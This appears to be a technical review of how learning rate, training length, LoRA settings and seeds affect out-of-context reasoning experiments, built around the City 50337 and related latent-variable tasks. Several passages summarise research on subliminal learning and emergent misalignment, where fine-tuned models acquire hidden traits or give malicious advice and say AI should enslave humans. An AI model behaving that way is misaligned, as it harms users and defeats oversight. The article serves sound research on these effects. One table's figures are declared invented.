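# How learning rate, training length, fine-tuning method and random seed affect out-of-context reasoning results

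## What these experiments measure and which training choices they involve

A language model does out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) when it answers a question using information that appeared in its training data but not in the prompt. With in-context reasoning, the relevant facts, or the steps from them to the answer, appear in the prompt or in the text the model writes before it answers.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) first defined out-of-context reasoning and illustrated it with a toy example. One training document states that a fictitious company, Latent AI, makes a chatbot named Pangolin. Another states that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt then asks, in English, how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt contains neither "Pangolin" nor "German", and the model may not write out intermediate steps, so a reply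 in German has to draw on both documents.

Definitions of out-of-context reasoning still differ on borderline cases. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, includes any conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning appears in neither the prompt nor the model's written output, so arithmetic done without written steps counts. Fine-tuning experiments cover a narrower case. Researchers fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a small set of new documents, and then ask it about something the documents are relevant to.

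Researchers study out-of-context reasoning largely because of its implications for AI safety. If a developer deletes a dangerous fact from the training data, a model might still infer it from hints scattered through the remaining data. It is also hard to monitor conclusions that a model never writes down.

### The inductive form: City 50337

The Pangolin documents state their facts outright. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead tests inductive OOCR, a term it introduced for inferring a hidden value from many training examples that each give only partial evidence of it, and then using that value in other tasks. The hidden value is called the latent variable, *z*. One procedure generates training documents that depend on *z*, and a second generates test questions that also depend on *z* but differ in form from the documents. A model can do well on the questions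 only if it has learned *z*.

In one of their experiments, *z* is the identity of a place with the code name "City 50337", which is Paris. One training document asks for the distance from City 50337 to Santiago and gives the answer as 11,800 kilometres. Other documents ask for its distance from hundreds of other cities, and some ask for a compass direction instead. A single distance narrows the location only to a circle on the globe, and the circle is imprecise because the researchers added random error to the figures. They also left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres, so that no nearby city could reveal the location. A person with a globe and all the documents could still find Paris by looking for where the circles meet.

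The model sees each piece of evidence in a separate training document, and the test prompt contains only a question, such as which city the code name stands for, what country it is in, or what people commonly eat there. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models identified the city correctly 56% of the time on average. The same design works for other latent variables, such as the bias of a coin, where each document reports one flip, or an arithmetic function, where each document gives one input and its output.

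Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) describe a related task they call out-of-context abduction. The training documents explicitly state general facts, and the model must pick the fact that best explains some new observations.

### Two scores and a baseline

The training-task score measures performance on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. For City 50337, these are distances to cities left out of the training set, and the score is the error in kilometres. The OOCR score measures performance on a different kind of question, which the model can answer only by knowing the latent variable. For the question of which country City 50337 is in, the score is the probability the model assigns to France.

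A model can do well on the training task and badly on the OOCR questions. It may have learned to predict distances from City 50337 accurately without linking the code name to the word "Paris" in a way that helps it answer a plain question. If it also does poorly on the training task, it has not learned the evidence, and we should expect it to fail the OOCR questions.

The OOCR score also needs a baseline, because Paris is a likely guess for any unnamed city. The original model is a poor baseline for open questions, since it mostly declines to answer when a code name is unfamiliar. Treutlein and colleagues instead measured how often the fine-tuned model gave each correct answer across all prompts of the same type, regardless of the code name. Each of their runs covered five cities, so a model that answered "Paris" for all five code names would score 20%, the same as its baseline.

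A positive result means that a particular model, after a particular course of training, beats such a baseline on questions about the latent variable without having read the answer in a document. A few careful runs can support this, because it is only a claim that something can happen. People usually want a negative result to support a stronger claim, that the model cannot infer this latent variable from this data under any reasonable course of training. Nobody has done most of the runs that this stronger claim covers.

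### What happens in a fine-tuning run

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers arranged in matrices. Fine-tuning changes them in small steps. At each step the training program takes some examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct text. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the other way. In the simplest version a gradient step is

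W ← W − ηg,

where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, the number that sets the size of the step. Many fine-tuning runs use an optimiser named Adam, which rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the raw size of its gradient.

A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model. If the rate is too high, training can destroy abilities the model already had, so experimenters add a coherence check, which tests whether the fine-tuned model still writes sensible text. Thinking Machines, an AI company, says in its documentation that the learning rate is usually the most important hyperparameter (a value set before training).

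The batch size is the number of examples in each step, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. With 3,200 examples and a batch size of 32, an epoch takes 100 steps and three epochs take 300. With a batch size of 16, three epochs take 600 steps, each with a noisier gradient. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to how far a run has moved the weights unless the batch size and learning rate are also reported.

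The experimenter also chooses which weights may move. In full fine-tuning, all of them may. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *LoRA* because full fine-tuning of a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, yields another 175 billion weights to store for every new task. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a weight matrix W becomes

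W' = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA has the same shape as W but is built from far fewer adjustable numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with r = 16 adjusts 131,072 numbers, which is 1/128 of the roughly 16.8 million weights adjusted in full fine-tuning.

The rank r limits how varied the change can be. BA is a sum of r terms, each of which maps one direction in the matrix's input to one direction in its output, so rank 1 allows only one such mapping per matrix. The scaling factor α sets how much weight BA gets. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and the model behaves as before until training begins. They also observe that under Adam, with suitably scaled starting values, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Two studies that report the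 same learning rate can therefore train at different strengths if one uses α/r = 1 and the other α/r = 2.

Dividing by r turns the sum of r pieces into an average, so with α fixed, the size of the early updates is almost independent of the rank. Thinking Machines fixed α at 32 for all ranks and saw nearly identical learning curves at the start of training. But the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, gives twice the rank as the typical value of α. This keeps α/r at 2, so the pieces are no longer averaged and a higher rank also makes the early updates stronger. Comparing ranks therefore requires knowing how α was set in each run.

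Many OOCR studies fine-tune OpenAI's models through its online service. OpenAI does not disclose the procedure it uses, so these experimenters cannot see the training details. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) therefore focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train on their own machines.

### What the seed changes

A setting is one combination of learning rate, batch size, training length and fine-tuning method. A run is one complete fine-tuning from the starting model, and a sweep is a planned set of runs over many settings. Two runs at the same setting can give different results because some choices in training are random. The seed is the number that determines those choices.

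The random seed normally determines the order of the training examples, and so which examples share a batch. With LoRA, it also determines the starting values of the matrix A. These values affect training from the first step. B starts at zero, so that step changes only B, and B can respond only to the input directions that A selects. Full fine-tuning adds no new matrices, so it lacks this source of variation. Some runs also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the signal at each step to discourage the model from memorising its examples, and the seed determines which part.

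Some studies also change the data between runs. Treutlein and colleagues gave each run new code names, new phrasings and a new data order. When one model writes the training data for another, researchers may generate new data for each run. This makes the test broader, because success cannot depend on one lucky code name. But the spread of scores then combines the randomness of training with differences between datasets, so readers cannot tell how much reshuffling alone would have changed the scores.

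Between-run variance, in the strict sense, is how much the score differs among runs that have the same settings but different seeds. Asking one fine-tuned model the same question a hundred times gives a more precise score for that run but no information about how other runs would score.

### Two related effects that serve as evidence

Few researchers have directly swept training settings on latent-variable tasks. Much of the available evidence comes from work on two other effects of fine-tuning, where researchers have varied the settings more widely.

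In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that does not mention the trait. In the standard example, from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

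Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then behaved badly outside coding. Examples in the earlier *Emergent Misalignment* include giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans.

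Writers differ on whether these effects count as OOCR. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews emergent misalignment under OOCR, whereas Evans lists the original papers on both effects under "miscellaneous related papers", separately from the inductive papers. Experiments on these effects use the same procedure as the City 50337 experiment. Researchers fine-tune a model on narrow data, then ask it questions of another kind, and they must likewise choose a learning rate, number of epochs and rank.

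These experiments differ enough that a finding from one may not hold for another. Paris can be worked out from the distances, but a love of owls does not follow from a list of numbers in this way. Emergent misalignment has no correct hidden value to recover, and its score is a rate of bad behaviour. If the learning rate determines whether a student picks up the owl preference, that is a good reason to vary the learning rate in a latent-variable experiment, but a weak reason to expect the same value to work there.

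### The trouble with a single run

A single fine-tuning run at one setting cannot show whether a model is unable to do a task or could do it after different training. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model once on the City 50337 distance data, and afterwards it names Paris no more often than the baseline. The model may be unable to combine the distances, or the learning rate may have been too low, the run too short, or the result specific to that random seed. A good score on the training task would show that the model had learned to predict distances, but it might still have needed another setting to connect the code name to Paris.

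Berglund and colleagues' models failed the Pangolin task under a standard fine-tuning setup. The researchers then added many paraphrases of each chatbot description to the training set, and the models succeeded on the simpler version of the task, where the prompt names the chatbot. This fix changed the data rather than the learning rate or the seed, but a researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly reported that the models lacked the ability.

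## Starting from the settings of the original latent-variable experiments

Anyone planning an inductive OOCR experiment will probably look first at the settings in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., NeurIPS 2024). Treutlein and colleagues devised five latent-variable tasks and trained many models on each. Most of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI has since scheduled for shutdown, so the settings below can guide the design of a new experiment, but nobody can follow them exactly.

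### The five tasks and their settings

- **Locations.** This is the City 50337 task, with five hidden cities in each run.
- **Coins.** Each document reports one flip of one of four named coins. Two are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails, and the questions ask about the bias.
- **Functions.** Documents give inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with random six-letter names, and the model must then define or invert the functions.
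- **Mixture of Functions.** Each document applies one of two functions to three numbers without naming it, and the model must then identify which two functions were in use.
- **Parity Learning.** Eight variables with random names each equal 0 or 1. Documents show whether the sum of several of them is odd or even, and the questions depend on the value of individual variables.

Treutlein and colleagues used these settings on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The number of steps follows from the examples, epochs and batch size.

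| Task | Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Learning-rate multiplier | Steps | GPT-3.5 runs | GPT-4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 25,225 | 1 | 32 | 10 | about 790 | 10 | 5 |
| Coins | 6,000 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 6,000 | 24 | 8 |
| Functions | 96,000 | 1 | 64 | 8 | 1,500 | 10 | none |
| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1,500 | 20 | 10 |
| Parity Learning | 32,000 | 1 | 64 | 10 | 500 | 10 | 5 |

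The settings differ a good deal between tasks. The Coins models trained for twelve times as many steps as the Parity models, with a learning rate multiplier one tenth as large. The two tasks with a batch size of 4 also have the two lowest multipliers. The researchers explain only that they chose the values after preliminary experiments on GPT-3.5.

Four of the tasks ran for a single epoch, but their training data repeated much of the evidence. In Locations, each question about a code name and a known city came in five phrasings. Each combination of a function and an input appeared about 13 times in Functions and about 45 times in Mixture of Functions. A replication that uses a single epoch but states each fact only once will give the model far less training on each fact.

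The GPT-3.5 column also covers three versions of the model. Locations and Parity Learning used one, Coins used another, and Functions and Mixture of Functions used a third. For Mixture of Functions, the researchers chose a different version to get around OpenAI's limits on fine-tuning each one. The multipliers of 10 and 2 were therefore applied to different starting models, which may partly explain the gap between them.

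The table lists 102 runs across five tasks, with only one setting per task. That is a lot of repetition for an OOCR study, and it makes the averages fairly trustworthy for those five settings, but the runs provide almost no information about results at other settings.

### What the models learned

On the Locations task, the GPT-3.5 models predicted distances to held-out cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. They did worse on cities within 2,000 kilometres of the unknown city, a range excluded from training. They named the unknown city 56% of the time and gave the correct local food a probability of 57% when the four wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

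In earlier trials with Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers attributed this to a bias toward famous places that the model had acquired before fine-tuning, so they used Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos instead. An experimenter who started with Ankara could have recorded a failure caused by the choice of city.

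On Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning also often led the models to answer in an invalid form, such as a number where the question called for "True" or "False". The researchers suspected overfitting to training data in which every answer was 0 or 1. For several question types, they therefore added worked examples to the prompt to restore the model's ordinary abilities. These examples used other variables, whose values the prompt supplied. Without a step like this, a model could score badly even if it had learned the hidden value.

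When the researchers asked the Coins models whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model favoured 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 favoured it more strongly. From how strongly each model favoured 0.8, the researchers could tell which bias 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had trained on. A single run could not have revealed this, because the model would have favoured 0.8 whichever bias it had trained on. The two biases are also close enough that even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to choose correctly between them 90% of the time.

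On Functions, the models could define most of the simple functions but struggled with ones such as 3x + 2. They could also work backwards from an output to an input. Combining functions was harder. The researchers trained the models to combine eight of the functions, then tested them on the other eleven, leaving out those that return true or false. Scores were 6% above the baseline for applying one function after another and 20% above it for adding or subtracting their outputs. This was the only time in the study that the training data included examples of an OOCR test.

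Mixture of Functions is the clearest example of how much the two kinds of score can differ. GPT-3.5 learned the training task almost perfectly but was poor at picking out the two functions from a list of five, though still better than the baseline. An experimenter who chose settings by the training-task score alone would have seen no room for improvement.

GPT-4 had higher OOCR scores than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers trained both. (They write in one sentence of the appendix that GPT-3.5 scored higher, but this contradicts the main text and looks like a mistake.) GPT-4 did better on the training task itself only for Locations, where its error was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. On the other three, the two models predicted held-out training examples about equally well, even though their OOCR scores differed.

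As a check, the researchers also gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 training documents in its prompt. It did no better than the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, and worse than the fine-tuned models on the other two tasks. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models were recalling a few documents and working out the answer from them when asked.

Treutlein and colleagues write that performance "can be both high variance and sensitive to prompts", especially with more complex hidden structures such as the mixture. They also chose their tasks and questions to demonstrate inductive OOCR. For every task except Locations, they wrote the training data as Python code or in a similar terse format, after finding in preliminary experiments that a code format worked better. For Coins, they tried several wordings of the free-form question and kept the one that seemed to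 work slightly better. These choices are reasonable in a study of whether models can do something at all, but they mean that the scores come from favourable conditions, and a first attempt at a new latent variable may well do worse.

### Why x − 1 and not x + 5?

Averaged over ten runs, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time, but it showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. This is surprising because the two functions look equally easy. Both were among the eleven functions that the model saw only as inputs and outputs, so extra practice does not explain the difference.

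The first of the researchers' three possible explanations is that the model had learned roughly what the function does but could not state the exact number. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which suggests that it knew the function added something small. The researchers are unsure why this would affect x + 5 but not x − 1. They mention the model's earlier training data, tokenization, and interference from the other functions in the same run as possible reasons.

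Their second explanation is the random names. Some, such as those beginning with "py", seemed to make the model misread the question, and it replied with the kind of message Python prints for a function object instead of the requested definition. The last explanation is noise. Results for single functions are less reliable than the overall averages, and another set of runs might have come out differently.

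Noise and unlucky names seem the least likely of these explanations for a score of zero. Scores cannot be negative, so an average near zero means nearly every run scored near zero. Each of the ten runs had new names and newly drawn data, so bad luck would have had to affect all ten. The cause is more likely to be something the runs shared, such as the 19 functions, the starting model, the learning-rate multiplier of 8, the batch size of 64 or the single epoch. The researchers' list leaves out the learning rate, but it remains a possible cause because they report no runs at another multiplier.

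Addition itself was not the obstacle, since the models could define functions such as x + 883 in a separate experiment with constants of up to 1,000, although that function had extra practice examples. A definition counted as correct only if it gave the right outputs when the researchers ran it, so an answer of x + 3 scored zero, just as an unrelated answer would. Wrong answers to a question about a latent variable are therefore worth reading before one concludes that the model learned nothing.

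### What the published settings leave out

The learning rates in the table are not really learning rates. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reference page for its fine-tuning service, defines the multiplier as a scaling factor for the learning rate. In symbols,

η = m × η₀,

where m is the multiplier and η₀ is a base rate that the page does not give. A multiplier of 10 is ten times an unknown number, and nobody can convert it into a value to type into a training program for an open-weight model.

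A learning rate multiplier of 10 may not mean ten times the default learning rate. If users don't set a multiplier, the service chooses one, and a user in the forum thread *Learning Rate Multiplier Values* warned that this automatic value is not necessarily 1 and might be 2 or 0.2, depending on the model and the data. This is one user's account and OpenAI may do things differently, but it is a good reason not to read the multipliers as multiples of a default.

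The GPT-4 runs reused settings that the researchers had chosen on GPT-3.5. In another forum thread, *Finetuning*, someone writing on behalf of OpenAI advised against assuming that settings carry over between models. According to the post, the best values differ between models even with the same data, and finding them requires training repeatedly and watching the loss. GPT-4 might therefore have done even better with settings chosen for it. But Treutlein and colleagues are cautious about attributing the gap between the two models to size, because the models may also differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tuned them.

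Users of the service also cannot tell whether they are doing LoRA or full fine-tuning. OpenAI's "method" setting selects the kind of training (from example answers, from preferences between answers, or by reinforcement learning) and does not control which weights are updated. When the Coins models learned more extreme biases than the data contained, the researchers lacked the details to rule out a hidden step in OpenAI's procedure as the cause.

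Some hosted services disclose more about the training settings. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model through Together AI and could report an actual learning rate of 0.0002 and a LoRA rank of 32. He too tried only one set of hyperparameters, and notes that different ones might have produced a clearer pattern.

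The repeated runs in *Connecting the Dots* do not isolate the effect of the seed either, since the data changed too. What changed depended on the task:

- In Locations, the code names, the known cities and the phrasings changed.
- In Coins, the four names stayed the same, but the biases attached to them changed, and half the runs used 0.7 and half 0.8.
- In Functions and Parity Learning, the researchers drew new variable names and new training data for each run.
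- In Mixture of Functions, the latent variable itself changed. The ten GPT-4 runs each had a different pair of functions, and the twenty GPT-3.5 runs covered each pair twice.

If two GPT-4 runs on the mixture task scored differently, one pair of functions may have been harder than the other. The study's error bars are 90% confidence intervals for the average over runs, so they also reflect these differences in difficulty. To isolate the effect of the seed, someone would have to train several times on the same file with different seeds. OpenAI's *List fine-tuning jobs* shows a seed for each job, so users can note which seed a run had.

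### Moving the tasks to open models

Treutlein and colleagues also repeated Parity Learning on open models, using the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3, with ten runs for each. For these runs they could state the learning rate, which rose over the first 100 steps to a peak of 0.00001 and then fell gradually to a tenth of that. They used LoRA, a batch size of 64 and 6,000 steps, which comes to 384,000 training examples.

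The Llama 3 runs used 384,000 examples, twelve times the 32,000 of the GPT runs, at the same batch size. The researchers do not say whether they tried shorter training first or how it went. It is also unclear whether the 384,000 examples were all newly drawn or included repeated passes over a smaller set. If someone trained Llama 3 for only 500 steps, copying the GPT row of the table, and found no OOCR, the result would be hard to interpret.

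Both sizes of Llama beat the baseline. The smaller model did better when asked directly for a variable's value, and the larger one did better when it had to use the value, for instance to decide which of two words a short program would print. Both sizes were trained with the same settings, so the difference could come from the models themselves or from the settings suiting one of them better. The paper's description of these runs also omits the LoRA rank and the scaling factor α, so readers can't reproduce even these runs exactly from the paper.

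A limited search found one later replication on an open model, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), which covers Locations and Functions on Google's Gemma. Treutlein and colleagues must have compared at least a few settings in their preliminary work, but the search found no published sweep of learning rate, epochs or LoRA rank on any of the five tasks. It is therefore unclear, for instance, how the 56% on Locations would change if the learning rate were halved or doubled.

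The original models will not supply them either. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for the GPT-3.5 version used in the Coins runs, and 23 October 2026 for the version used in Locations and Parity Learning, for GPT-4, and for fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has already closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and it will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

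A sweep on these tasks therefore has to use open-weight models. The researchers published their code, and an experimenter can reuse the data, questions and baselines with a new model but will have to tune the learning rate again.

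## Setting the learning rate and batch size

Moving a latent-variable task to an open-weight model means setting the learning rate directly, and a poor choice can hide an ability the model has. Out-of-context reasoning should appear only within a range of rates. At lower rates the model does not learn the training task, and at higher rates it memorises its examples, answers every question in the format of the training data, or stops writing sensible text.

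### Why the band has two edges

The lowest workable learning rate depends on how far the weights can move during training. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, so T steps move it by at most about ηT. At a rate of 0.00001, 500 steps move a weight by at most about 0.005, and usually by much less because some steps cancel others. A rate that is too low for 500 steps may therefore be high enough for 6,000.

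The upper edge comes from overshooting. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w as L = ½λw², where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is λw, so one plain gradient step gives

w ← (1 − ηλ)w.

If η is larger than 2/λ, the factor in brackets is below −1. Each step then lands further from the minimum than the last, so the loss grows. In a model with many weights, the direction in which the loss curves most sharply sets this limit. Real networks can often train somewhat above this limit, as Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Rate Matters*, but not far above it.

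Their own experiments include a good example of a complete band, from fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems with LoRA at rank 128. This is an ordinary training task, not OOCR. The figures are percentages of test problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
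| 0.000063 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| 0.0002 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 0.00036 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.00063 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.0011 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 |
| 0.0036 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Lee and colleagues highlight scores of at least 18.5%, about 90% of the maximum. At batch size 64, learning rates from 0.00036 to 0.0011 reach that threshold, a range of about a factor of three. At batch size 16, only two neighbouring rates do. Accuracy also falls much faster above the best learning rate than below it. At batch size 64, a tenth of the best rate still gives 13.2%, while about six times the best rate gives 1.5%.

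Results can also vary between runs when the learning rate is near the top of the usable range. DoRA, a variant of LoRA, averaged 12.9% at a learning rate of 0.002 and batch size 128, with a standard deviation of 10 points over three runs. One collapsed run and two normal ones would produce about that spread.

Fine-tuning can damage a model well before its accuracy collapses. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies models that normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but can stop doing so when fine-tuned. It tested learning rates of 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00002, with one run at each. At higher rates, Olmo-3-7B lost valid reasoning sooner and got worse at school mathematics faster. For another model, a lower rate only delayed this loss of reasoning. An OOCR experiment risks the same kind of damage because its test questions rely on abilities that the training documents never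 exercise.

A published learning rate is often the peak of a schedule. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, the learning rate in single-epoch runs falls linearly from 0.000075 to zero. For longer runs, the researchers used a constant 0.0000375, the average of that schedule, to keep the amount of change in the first epoch roughly comparable. Someone who copied 0.000075 as a constant rate would train at twice the average rate of the original single-epoch runs.

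### Three checks at every rate

- **The training-task score**, on held-out examples. A model that has only memorised its documents will do well on those documents and badly here.
- **Coherence.** A common method is to have a second language model grade the answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reuse a prompt that asks for a coherence grade from 0 to 100 and allows a wrong answer to score 100, provided it makes sense. For a latent-variable task it is worth adding control questions that have the same form as the test but use a familiar name, such as "What country is Madrid in?" A model that replies with a number of kilometres has got stuck in the training format.
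- **The OOCR score against the shuffled-prompt baseline.** This is the baseline from *Connecting the Dots* that ignores which code name a question contains. The experimenter has to recompute it at every rate, because a higher rate may make the model say "Paris" more often for every code name.

The table below shows how these checks might come out for the City 50337 task. **All of its numbers are invented.**

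| Learning rate | Distance error on held-out cities | Control questions answered sensibly | Unknown city named correctly | Shuffled-prompt baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2,900 km | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.00003 | 300 km | 98% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 300 km | 96% | 55% | 19% |
| 0.0003 | 300 km | 58% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.001 | 5,100 km | 6% | 1% | 1% |

The distance error is the same at the three middle rates, but the OOCR score rises from 23% to 55% and then falls to 27%. An experimenter who tuned on the distance error alone could have chosen 0.00003 and reported that the model cannot name the city. At 0.0003 the model also fails many of the control questions, so some of its failures on the unknown city are probably unrelated to the latent variable. The first and last rows provide no evidence about OOCR, because the model never learned the distances in the first and training broke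 the model in the last.

No one has shown that latent-variable tasks behave exactly like this, but the learning rate plausibly affects whether the model links City 50337 to what it already knows about Paris or learns only enough to predict distances. The Mixture of Functions runs show at least that the two scores don't always change together.

A graded score helps in a sweep because the right answer may become more likely before it becomes the model's first choice. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* therefore reports both accuracy and the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the incorrect answer's.

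The number of test questions matters too. Zhang and colleagues compared runs with different learning-rate schedules and looked for pairs in which the run that had learned the training data better was also less misaligned. With 24 general questions, the largest such gap in their harmlessness score was 19 points out of 100. With 200 questions, it was 4. They had sampled 50 answers to each question, so the gap shrank because they added questions, not answers. A sweep that relies on two dozen questions can easily produce a "best" learning rate by chance.

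### What sweeps have found so far

No published study seems to have found both the lowest and highest learning rates that work for a latent-variable task. Even at the original settings, Treutlein and colleagues call the absolute level of performance unreliable, and results for x − 1 and x + 5 differed at the same learning rate. Failure on one latent variable is therefore weak evidence that the learning rate is wrong, and the average over several variables is a safer basis for judging each rate.

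There is slightly more evidence on emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on risky financial advice, at learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003. They also varied the learning-rate schedule, using warm-ups of 5, 30 or 80 steps in runs of about 300 steps, and rates that rose and fell repeatedly. They looked for a run that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned, but found none. The further the training loss fell, the more misaligned the model became. On their largest set of harmful questions, the correlation between training loss and the alignment score was 0.84.

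If this holds generally, training loss is a fairly good guide to emergent misalignment, though the Mixture of Functions result suggests it is not for latent variables. But the two learning rates differ by a factor of three and both worked, which shows only that the range of workable rates for this model is at least that wide. The upper and lower limits of that range are unknown.

Other studies are less informative because they leave out failures. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned seven open models to misbehave in several ways, including emergent misalignment, and excluded the runs in which the misbehaviour did not take hold. That was reasonable because they were studying what further training does to a misaligned model. They also dropped subliminal learning because they could not induce it reliably across models and datasets. Some of these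 failures may have come from a learning rate outside the band for a particular model, which a sweep for each model could test.

### Why LoRA and full fine-tuning need different rates

The best learning rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The main evidence comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025), which trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. It compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, and swept the learning rate separately for each condition. Each main run lasted one epoch at a constant rate. In a further sweep of 14 models on the instruction data, the fitted ratio of the best LoRA rate to the best full fine-tuning rate was 9.8.

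Thinking Machines judged its supervised runs by their loss on the same kind of data they were trained on, which counts as a training-task score here. The factor of ten therefore compares the learning rates at which each method best learns its training data. It is an open question whether OOCR peaks at the same learning rates.

The company says it has no adequate explanation for the ratio. It tried to derive the ratio and got the model's width (the number of values that pass between layers) divided by 2α. For a width of 4,096 and α = 32, this gives 64, far from the measured 10.

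Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, offer a partial theory. In full fine-tuning, each output of a layer depends on n weights, where n is the width. If all n weights move by η in a coordinated way, the output changes by about ηn, so the best rate should shrink in proportion to 1/n. For LoRA with the usual start (A random, B zero), they find that the output changes in one step by an amount that grows like the larger of

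ηsr and η²srn,

where r is the rank and s is the number that multiplies BA, which is α/r in the standard form. Keeping this change at a fixed size as the model gets wider gives

η ∝ 1/√(srn).

This falls more slowly with width than 1/n does, so LoRA should need the higher learning rate in wide models. The theory also implies that the ratio between the two rates grows with the square root of the width, whereas Thinking Machines found that it did not depend on width. This difference may be hard to detect in practice, because making a model four times as wide would only double the ratio. Chen and colleagues also make simplifying assumptions, such as training a single layer and using a version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. It is best to treat the factor of ten as an empirical pattern and a starting point for a sweep.

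The same formula shows how the best rate depends on the scaling convention.

| Convention | Multiplier s | Best rate when the rank goes up fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| α fixed, for example at 32 | α/r | about the same |
| α equal to r, or to 2r | constant | half as high |
| α fixed, divided by √r | α/√r | about 0.7 times as high |

With α fixed, the rank cancels out of the formula, and experiments are consistent with this. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 and found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on a small Llama model, but rates slightly above the best one made training diverge. When they held the multiplier at 1, the best rate fell as the rank rose. Experiments that set α equal to r therefore need a lower rate at higher ranks, which is relevant to the dispute over rank in subliminal learning.

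Conventions for setting the multiplier differ widely. The Gemma runs in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* use r = 64 and α = 32, which gives a multiplier of 0.5. Lee and colleagues set α equal to r, which gives 1. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) divide an α of 64 by the square root of a rank of 16, which gives 16.

The best ratio of LoRA to full fine-tuning learning rate also depends on the length of the run, because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero and the effective learning rate rises as B grows. Thinking Machines suggests a ratio nearer 15 for runs under about 100 steps, though it calls the evidence anecdotal. The latent-variable runs in *Connecting the Dots* took 500 steps or more, so 10 is the better guess for them.

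According to Thinking Machines' documentation, a common mistake is to switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA without changing the learning rate. In the Gemma table, using a tenth of the best rate at batch size 64 reduces accuracy by about a third without causing an error. An experimenter who made this mistake on an OOCR task could conclude that LoRA prevents OOCR when the model had just learned too little.

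Alderete and colleagues measured how much the choice of learning rate can distort a comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. They trained matched 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts, with up to 15 seeds per condition. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points when the models trained on the label alone. For one of the two architectures, they then used the same search to choose both learning rates, and the two methods were equivalent within a margin they had set in advance.

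### How tuning shrank the claimed gains of LoRA variants

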